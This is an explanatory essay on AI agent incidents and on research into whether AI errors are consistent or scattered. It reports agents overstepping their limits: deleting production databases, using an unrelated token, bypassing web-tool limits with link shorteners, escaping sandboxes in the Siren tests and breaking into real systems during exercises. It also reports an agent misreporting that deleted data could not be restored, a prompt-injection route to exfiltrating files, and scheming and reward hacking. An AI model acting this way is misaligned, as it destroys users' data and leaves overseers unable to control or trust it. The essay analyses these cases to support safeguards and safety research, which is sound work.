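On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the public details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day.

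According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes, when it found that some login details did not match. It could have stopped and reported this, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's data.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to another company's service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, and he writes that they had no idea it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume turned out to hold production data, the live records that customers depend on. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to Crane, also wiped the backups,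 because Railway stored them on the same volume.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

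Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the main technical facts. On the user's machine, the agent found a long-lived token that gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the option was not obvious when creating one. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab explained that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" elsewhere. The recovery shows that a copy survived, but Crane could not reach it on the morning he needed it.

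The rest of the story relies on Crane's account, including the task, the mismatch, the unrelated file and the agent's rules. He was angry with both vendors, but some critics Computing cites thought his own company's setup was equally to blame. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

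### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot itself, though many readers took the agent's reply as an explanation.

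A language model composes an answer like this from the text it is given, which by then included the rules, the command and its result, and a question from an angry user. Another model that had never touched the database could have written much the same confession from the same text. The explanation may be correct, but the model has no dependable record of what caused its earlier action. If Crane quoted the reply accurately, it does show that the agent had access to the rules and could recognize the deletion as a violation when asked.

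One of those rules was also narrower than the agent's confession made it sound. It prohibited destructive "git commands", but git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent argued afterwards that the deletion was worse than anything on the list, which is true, but it may not have read the rule that broadly before it acted. If so, the specification would be partly at fault, because it banned one kind of destructive command but not a more dangerous kind. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which did cover the case but is much vaguer.

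The agent probably did not know what the volume held and ignored a general instruction to find out. A developer could test which of these mattered more by rerunning the session many times from just before the deletion, with and without an added line stating that the volume holds live customer data. If the agent deletes the volume in 40 of 100 runs without the line but only 2 of 100 with it, ignorance was the main cause. If it still deletes the volume in 35 runs with the line, the agent was disregarding the harm.

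Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. When Anthropic edited a record of one session to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. False information about the setting therefore can't fully explain that model's behavior. However, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

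### A code freeze at Replit and a shop at Anthropic

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the agent, said he had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his permission. He said it later attributed the deletion to panic after some database queries came back empty.

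The agent ignored an explicit rule that covered its action. The word "panic" adds little, for the same reasons as the PocketOS confession. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself. An agent's report on its own accident can therefore be wrong about the facts as well as the motive, and a user who believed this one might have given up on recoverable data.

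In Project Vend, the agent followed a poor rule, though no obstacle stood in its way. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it lost money overall. It seems to have been as accommodating as possible to customers, as a chatbot is to users, which is a bad policy for a shopkeeper.

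The agent also began to behave strangely. On March 31 it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about a meeting with security that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic could not say why the episode began. During a long task, an agent's own false statements become part of the text it works from, so one false statement can lead to others.

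In a second phase later that year, newer models had better tools and a fixed procedure for checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money.

Most workarounds are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for reading web pages, and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites, though Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

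When a technical limit blocks an AI agent, it may be a glitch that the user would like the agent to get past, or a boundary that someone set on purpose. Both can produce the same error message. An agent that has learned from thousands of glitches will tend to treat a boundary as another glitch.

### How often agents go past a boundary

Anthropic's Siren test measures whether AI agents escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how researchers give an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leave something outside it that would help with the task, such as a password or a file. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and that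 the six Claude models tested ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found, in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios, which counted any use of outside material, Mythos 5 used such material in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

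This is a large improvement within a few model versions, and nobody has fully explained it. 杨 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that Anthropic suggests training on boundaries may have helped, along with other factors it has yet to identify. Some of the improvement may also come from the models getting better at recognizing tests. cheema points out that, under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but how far Mythos 5.2 does so is still unclear.

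Siren also provides evidence about why agents reach outside. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing wording that gave the model wide control of its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of everything it had looked at, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points for five of the six models. The models were responding less to pressure than to instructions that seemed to invite exploration, so much of the behavior looks like a reasonable response to a poor specification.

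That interpretation also fits the effect of better instructions. When the researchers named the type of sandbox and added six plain rules, every model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. One of the rules was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Such a rule is useful because its author doesn't have to predict the obstacle. Giving the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, probably because the agent no longer had to choose between exploiting a weakness and abandoning the task.

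An agent can also respond to an obstacle by leaving it out of its report. The hospital agent might be unable to open one ward's stock records and order only for the other wards. If it then reported that the job was complete, nobody would know that one ward's supplies had not been ordered. A developer who counted only harmful actions would miss this omission.

Researchers design the scenarios in tests like Siren to be tempting, so the resulting rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. Measured rates vary widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's figures, lists destructive behavior by Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, in 40% to 48% of coding tests, against 18% to 25% for the later Mythos Preview. But those tests used prefill, in which the evaluators write the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring, by contrast, found attempts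 to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs from the model). Still, if a long task takes 100 completions, a rate just under that limit could affect almost one task in 100.

Serious incidents appear to be far rarer. After the four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. An earlier, smaller scan had missed one of the four, so the count may be incomplete. The behavior is common in the right conditions, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of the British exercise in which it tried to get malicious code into a real project.

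### Permissions, confirmation, backups and training

Crane mainly concluded that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard, because the agent may not follow them. He wanted limits in the systems that carry out the agent's commands. The main options would have had different effects in the incidents above.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit | Cybersecurity exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | A token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted the volume. | An agent without access to the live database could not have deleted it. | Models without internet access could not have reached real systems. |
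| Confirmation by a person | It would probably have worked if the request had mentioned live data. | Lemkin would almost certainly have refused. | Approving every step would have been impractical. |
| Backups or delayed deletion | Railway's copies allowed recovery, but only after two days. | Lemkin was able to restore the data. | They could not undo a break-in at another organization. |

Narrower permissions work whatever the agent's reason for acting, but they are harder to set than they look. Most of the narrower Railway tokens that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, such as a single project, rather than which operations it allows, so a token for one project might still have deleted that project's data. Anthropic made a similar mistake in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. It allowed the agent to contact Anthropic's own servers, which the product requires. An outside researcher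 then showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. In both cases, people granted a permission for one purpose without realizing what else it covered.

Tight permissions also create more obstacles, which give an agent more occasions to improvise. Narrowing the agent's own access achieves little if a nearby file contains a password that grants broader access. Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials outside the isolated machine where the agent's code runs.

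Asking a person to confirm an agent's actions works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. Asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions would reduce the number of requests. It also matters whether the request is written by the agent or by the system it is acting on. If the PocketOS agent's account of the incident was right, it would have asked permission to delete a staging volume, and Crane might well have agreed. Railway's system could have checked what the volume contained and warned him that it held live data.

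Software can do some of this checking. Anthropic's auto mode reviews an agent's commands before they run and catches about 83% of overeager actions. That is a good result for a check that doesn't interrupt anyone, but about one in six overeager actions still gets through, which is too many when the action is deleting a company's records.

Delayed deletion and separate backups require the least foresight, because they work even if nobody predicted the obstacle, understood the permissions or read the request. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by software. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them. A working backup can restore files whether an agent or a person deleted them, so it helps even when the cause of a loss is disputed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October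 2026) describes a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had erased the finished episodes of a reality show. The broadcaster blamed human error and said the big problem was that the production company's backup had failed.

A backup has to be out of the agent's reach, and somebody has to notice the loss before the deletion becomes permanent. Many actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file, buying the last of a drug or breaking into another company's network. To prevent those, people have to rely on permissions and the agent's restraint.

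Training has improved that restraint, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests, and it is the only one of these remedies that applies wherever the agent is used. It also helps when other safeguards fail, as they did when a configuration error connected a supposedly sealed exercise to the internet. The best results in Siren came from combining the plain rules, the reporting tool and auto mode. With all three in place, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six never misused what they found.

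## Inconsistent errors versus consistent ones

AI agents often misbehave in some runs of a task and not in others, as Claude Mythos 5 did in nine of 43 runs of the British cybersecurity exercise. The hospital agent's repeated vaccine order may have been a lapse of this kind, but the agent would misorder blood thinners every month. An error that recurs every time may mean the system is pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, while an intermittent error is harder to attribute to any stable goal. Researchers disagree about which kind will dominate as AI systems become more capable.

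### The hot mess hypothesis

According to a common argument about AI risk, a superintelligent machine would pursue its goal so effectively that even a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this argument depends on the assumption that the machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning far more single-minded than any person or institution.

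He doubted that an advanced AI system would consistently pursue one goal. People are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet they change their aims and sabotage their own plans. When language models did something unexpected, they almost never seemed to be following a clear rival goal, and small changes in the wording of a request or the random seed could change what they did. He also argued that making everything a system does serve one goal is a severe constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex. He therefore proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

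Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. He took 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organizations and AI models, from four lists these volunteers provided. Without knowing his hypothesis, five volunteers ranked all 60 by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each of three groups (living creatures, organizations and AI models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

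The survey is evidence about what 11 people believed, and the six who judged coherence often disagreed with each other. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot experiment, and suggested that people may rate a clever animal as incoherent because they don't understand what it is doing. Readers who replied to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered other explanations. One was that the volunteers had listed well-known organizations. A company can become well known by being clever or well coordinated, but rarely does if it is neither. Among well-known companies, the two qualities would then seem to trade off even if they were unrelated among companies in general. Another was that a thermostat looks single-minded only in the narrow setting it was made for.

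Inconsistency also does not make a powerful system harmless, because, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged, a system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. If its capabilities grow tenfold while the share it applies coherently falls by half, it is still five times as effective as before.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and split their errors into a consistent and an inconsistent part, using a standard formula from statistics:

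error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, while one whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. The team then defined

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

This runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

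Suppose a question has two options, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The error of each attempt is the squared distance of its score from 1. If the model is right with probability p, its average score is p, so bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). Their sum is 1 − p, so variance as a fraction of the total is p.

| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
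|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The last model is the best of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because error-incoherence measures the makeup of a model's errors and not how many there are.

For a single two-option question, error-incoherence equals accuracy, but over many questions it can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. Suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions. The first has fixed gaps in its knowledge. It is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on the other 20, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second is a little unreliable everywhere. It answers each question correctly four times out of five, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

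### Longer attempts

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, with leading reasoning models of the time: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects), 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

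Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the team used ten prompts, each with a different set of sample questions, and collected three answers per prompt, so the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. For the software problems, they scored each automatic test separately. If a model's code passed a given test in 24 of 30 runs, the error on that test was 0.2, of which 0.16 was variance.

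The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of an attempt. This held for all the models and types of task, whether the team measured length in words of reasoning or actions taken. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. The result on the software problems was similar. Comparing attempts at the same question is a good way to control for difficulty. The similar accuracy also weakens the objection that long tasks simply produce more slips.

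But the control does not rule out every effect of the questions themselves. A short argument might lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could make any of the four seem plausible. Any person or model that thought longer about such a question would then give more varied answers. Confusion could also be the cause of longer reasoning rather than its result.

By contrast, deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspects that larger budgets help models detect and correct their errors. So the finding about length is no reason to cut a model's reasoning short, but an attempt that runs much longer than usual for its task may be a useful warning that another attempt would end differently.

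Nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models. One would be worth doing, but it would probably need harder questions, because newer models probably get many of these right.

### Larger models

The results on model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used had reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. On the easier groups, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest group, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence rose even as the models improved. Error-incoherence on the hardest group also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

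The team also ran a small experiment to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, and trained small models to imitate its steps. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

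RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the smaller models were pursuing the right goal but lacked the skill to reach it. In the terms used for the coin-seeking agents, this is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, but both count as bias. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he was confused by the distinction between lacking an ability and lacking a "propensity".

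RobertM's argument is stronger. KataGo's goal was to win, but it kept losing to the same trick, and those losses would score as almost pure bias. A consistent error may therefore come from either a wrong goal or a stable gap in skill, and error-incoherence does not distinguish between them.

They also disagreed about what the experiments on size had found. RobertM read most of them as showing that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest, and the increases for Qwen3 looked to him like noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were his 2023 survey and the experiment with the bowl-shaped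 surface. The evidence from actual language models is mixed, and the team's revised blog post also describes the relationship as mixed.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance, which measures inconsistent error, fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias, which measures consistent error, stayed the same.

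Averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 for the model in the table that is right 90% of the time. Its bias² would still be 0.01, so its total error would fall from 0.10 to 0.02 and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging would not change any of these values for the model that is always wrong.

This works for answers but is much harder for actions. The hospital agent could average ten demand forecasts, but it could not buy the region's antibiotics ten times and average the results. It could draft an order ten times before placing it, and ask the pharmacist for help if the drafts differed. That would catch some careless planning errors, but it probably would not have caught the antibiotic purchase, because every draft would have failed to account for the other hospitals.

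### What the word "incoherent" covers

Much of the dispute concerned the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one whose actions make no sense together. RobertM argued that the paper and its publicity shifted between this meaning and the technical one. He noted that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the technical definition. Sohl-Dickstein agreed on this point.

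The British exercise shows that a system can be inconsistent from one run to the next and still act with a clear purpose within a run. Mythos 5 stayed within its scope in 79% of runs. If those runs count as right, its error-incoherence was 0.79, so by this measure its misbehavior was mostly inconsistent. But trying to get malicious code into a real project takes a series of steps toward one end. A system may even vary its behavior because that serves its purpose, as a good poker player does by bluffing unpredictably.

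One of the researchers conceded part of this in a reply to RobertM. The researcher accepted that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed two other kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. Finally, the researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI alignment, especially for superintelligence.

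The team then revised its wording. In the ICLR abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, it had written that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. It changed this to say that the models' failures become more incoherent, and called the measure "error-incoherence". It also changed a heading in the blog post from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". Sohl-Dickstein took the blame for the post, writing that the team had put it together hastily and that parts of it were "sloppy". He still thought that RobertM was wrong about the paper itself. The revised abstract keeps the prediction that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

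### Whether the results extend to more capable systems

RobertM thinks that no plausible reading of the experiments supports conclusions about the difficulty of aligning far more capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends in models' errors have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. This is reasonable, and overall error has fallen regularly with size. But only a regular trend can be extended, and the relationship between size and error-incoherence is irregular. Error-incoherence does follow a regular trend with the length of an attempt, but that trend describes longer attempts by the same models. It would predict the errors of smarter systems only if those systems also work on tasks that are long and hard for them.

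The team's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. Hägele and colleagues reason that a language model is naturally a system that moves from one state to the next, and very few such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. They conclude that developers should not expect goal-directed behavior without considerable effort. RobertM replied, using an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that very few such systems produce grammatical English either, and that training is a directed search for the ones that do. AI companies are also putting great effort into building systems that can work toward difficult goals for a long time.

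Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about English, since almost every useful property takes work to instill. He still argued that companies train models to make fewer errors overall and pay little attention to how the errors divide into bias and variance. A model that made no errors would have both the right goal and the skill to reach it. He wants to know which of the two a very capable model still lacks when it falls slightly short.

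The experiments provide some evidence on that narrower question. If capabilities generalize further than goals, a capable system with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it can achieve that goal. Inconsistent errors are weak evidence against this view, and only for the kinds of task the team tested.

Those tasks all had clear right answers, so the results reveal little about systems with a flawed objective. Hägele and colleagues make this limitation explicit by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people intended. If the objective is poor, they expect the second part to dominate as the model becomes more capable and its other errors shrink. The clinic's scheduling system fits this prediction. It would assign all 100 hours to visits on every run,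 so its error-incoherence would be 0. Because of this prediction, the team wants researchers to pay relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals.

The measure is also an average over the cases someone chose to test. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away AI systems that scheme, behaving well until they can act on a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the tests include a situation in which the system acts on its goal.

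The same gap affects systems that hide nothing. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on ordinary two-option questions, but one question in 10,000 is of a kind its developers never imagined, and the model always makes the same harmful choice on it. Its error-incoherence would be 0.899, compared with 0.900 without those questions. In his essay, Sohl-Dickstein expected that incoherence would at least be obvious at every stage of development, unlike a subtle but single-minded misalignment. A developer would certainly notice this model's errors on ordinary questions, but the consistent error would be very hard to spot among them.

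## Whether mistakes are a separate risk from misalignment

Even perfectly consistent errors may not come from a wrong goal, and the difference matters when choosing what to research. If harmful mistakes are a form of misalignment, learning to give AI systems the right goals will deal with both problems. But a system with the right goals could still do great damage if mistakes are a separate risk.

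### The argument for a separate risk

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI system can want what its users want and still do grave harm.
2. Such harm has different causes and remedies from the harm done by systems with misaligned goals.
3. As systems become more capable, mistakes become rarer, but not as fast as the stakes grow.

If all three are true, aligning AI systems will not be enough to make them safe, and ordinary progress will not make up the difference. ("Want" is shorthand here for the result that a system steers toward, whether or not it has anything like a desire.)

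Hardly anyone disputes that well-meaning agents can cause harm, since doctors and engineers with excellent motives have caused deaths. People disagree mostly about whether such harm needs its own remedies, and whether AI systems will stop causing it as they become more capable.

### Trying to help and succeeding

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared it to a human assistant who is trying their best to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realize that H would object to it. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned in Christiano's sense.

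Suppose an AI assistant buys apples for a person because it thinks they like apples, but they prefer oranges. Christiano calls this behavior aligned because the assistant was trying to get the person what they wanted. He also allows that an aligned system might accidentally build a misaligned one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same idea.

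Christiano's definition directly supports the first premise. It also gives some support to the second, because he expected many of the problems he left out to need "totally different techniques". But he left them out partly because he thought they were much less urgent.

One reason to agree with Christiano is that a system trying to help also has a reason to reduce its own errors. He expected an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask its user which fruit to buy, based on how much the choice matters, how sure the assistant is and how annoying the question would be. The assistant might misjudge whether to ask, but this mistake can be undone by returning the apples.

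Other errors destroy the means of correcting them. A system that sincerely wants to help might convince people of a moral argument that is wrong but very persuasive. If it then asked them whether it had done the right thing, they would say yes.

### Reasons inside and outside the system

In their 2025 safety paper for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues list mistakes separately from misalignment and distinguish the two by where the reason for the harm lies. An intrinsic reason is in the system or its training, such as a faulty reward or a learned bias. It counts even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason is in the surroundings. For example, a system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, without having been told that the user is at a funeral. Harm is misalignment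 if it has intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse, while the funeral joke is a mistake because the reason for its harm is extrinsic.

Mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose informed oversight, in which overseers learn everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and judge whether they endorse it. This could expose a hidden motive, but it would not reveal a danger the system had missed, such as the destructive properties of a new compound. To address mistakes, they recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action for safety before it takes effect, and deploying systems in stages.

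They expect these ordinary engineering practices to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. With a few exceptions, such as military uses, they consider it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity. They therefore leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper.

Part of their reasoning is that defenses against attackers should also stop accidents. They often do, as when a bank's transfer limit stops a confused clerk as well as a thief. But people build such defenses to protect what they expect someone to attack, and nobody was protecting the wholesaler's antibiotics from a regular customer with a valid account.

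Some remedies also reduce both kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues want to contain misaligned models by monitoring them and limiting their access. Narrower permissions would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent's reason for it. The second premise is therefore more accurate about finding and removing the cause of a failure than about limiting the damage.

Their low estimate of the risk from mistakes also depends on how broadly they define misalignment. The hospital agent learned in training to base its orders on past use, so by their definition its blood-thinner orders would probably be misaligned, though most people would call them a mistake. Their own examples do not always fit the definition either. They count it as a mistake when a system misses sarcasm and seriously recommends putting glue on pizza, yet the inability to recognize sarcasm seems to lie inside the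 system.

### Harm from AI that does not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 283 cases, reported between 2012 and 2021, of AI products that harmed people because they did not work. A fraud-detection system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In another case, someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, and it returned a list of things not to do, because the language model behind it could not handle the negation. Both failures can be explained without a theory of the system's goals.

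Raji and colleagues sorted the failures into four groups: tasks that no AI could do, engineering errors, failures that appear only after deployment, and false claims about what a product can do. Failures after deployment include those caused by changed conditions and uses that the designers did not anticipate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the report by Bengio and colleagues, adopted this scheme and treated faulty products as a source of risk in their own right.

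Raji and colleagues also criticized researchers who worry about alignment. They argued that fear of badly specified objectives assumes developers can already get an AI system to carry out any objective they state clearly, and they called worries about losing control of such systems "extremely premature". That judgment is harder to defend now, because current models often pursue a stated objective well enough to exploit its flaws. Some worries about alignment also don't depend on that assumption. For example, the agents in CoinRun had a correct reward and still learned to run past the coin.

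Their proposals for fixing faulty products have held up better, and they support the second premise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading product claim without showing that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against a practice that causes substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. A regulator could use these powers against a benefits system that accuses innocent people. They would be much less useful against a product that works well but has a wrong goal nobody has noticed.

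Even so, researchers can classify similar failures as either mistakes or misalignment. Raji and colleagues count it as a failure to function when an algorithm misjudges which patients need hospital resources, mostly to the disadvantage of Black and lower-income patients. Shah and colleagues count a lending system's bias against minority applicants as misalignment.

### Design flaws as the origin of misalignment

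Other writers see misalignment as the result of flaws in well-meant designs. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide the causes of AI risk into misuse, misalignment and effects on society as a whole, and write that misalignment occurs "despite good human intentions". They treat accidents as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy grouped badly specified goals and failures to notice a change of context together as "accident risks". The catastrophe he feared from them was a highly intelligent system pursuing "a problematic goal" with nobody to check it.

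*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how an innocent mistake by designers could lead to misalignment. People reward behavior that looks good to them, even when it isn't. In one experiment, people trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by rating its attempts, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. A system that understood how people check its work could use such tricks only when they would not notice. Ngo and colleagues expect such training to produce goals that the system carries into new situations.

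This account shows that designers' mistakes can cause misalignment, but not that every mistake a system makes is misalignment. The joke at the funeral could have happened without a faulty reward or a wrong goal, because nobody had mentioned the funeral to the system.

Ngo and colleagues also give a good reason to distinguish mistakes from misalignment: greater capability can have opposite effects on them. They consider a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how much reward that outcome will bring. Better predictions reduce failures of competence, but they also help the system reach the wrong outcome if its reward estimates are biased.

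Suppose the hospital agent plans in this way, and its reward estimates ignore other hospitals. When it foresees a shortage, it buys everything the wholesaler has, which leaves the neighboring hospitals without the drug. Otherwise, its own wards run short. At first it foresees three shortages out of ten. After an upgrade it foresees nine, so its own wards run short once instead of seven times, but the neighboring hospitals go without the drug nine times instead of three.

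### Would it have acted differently had it known?

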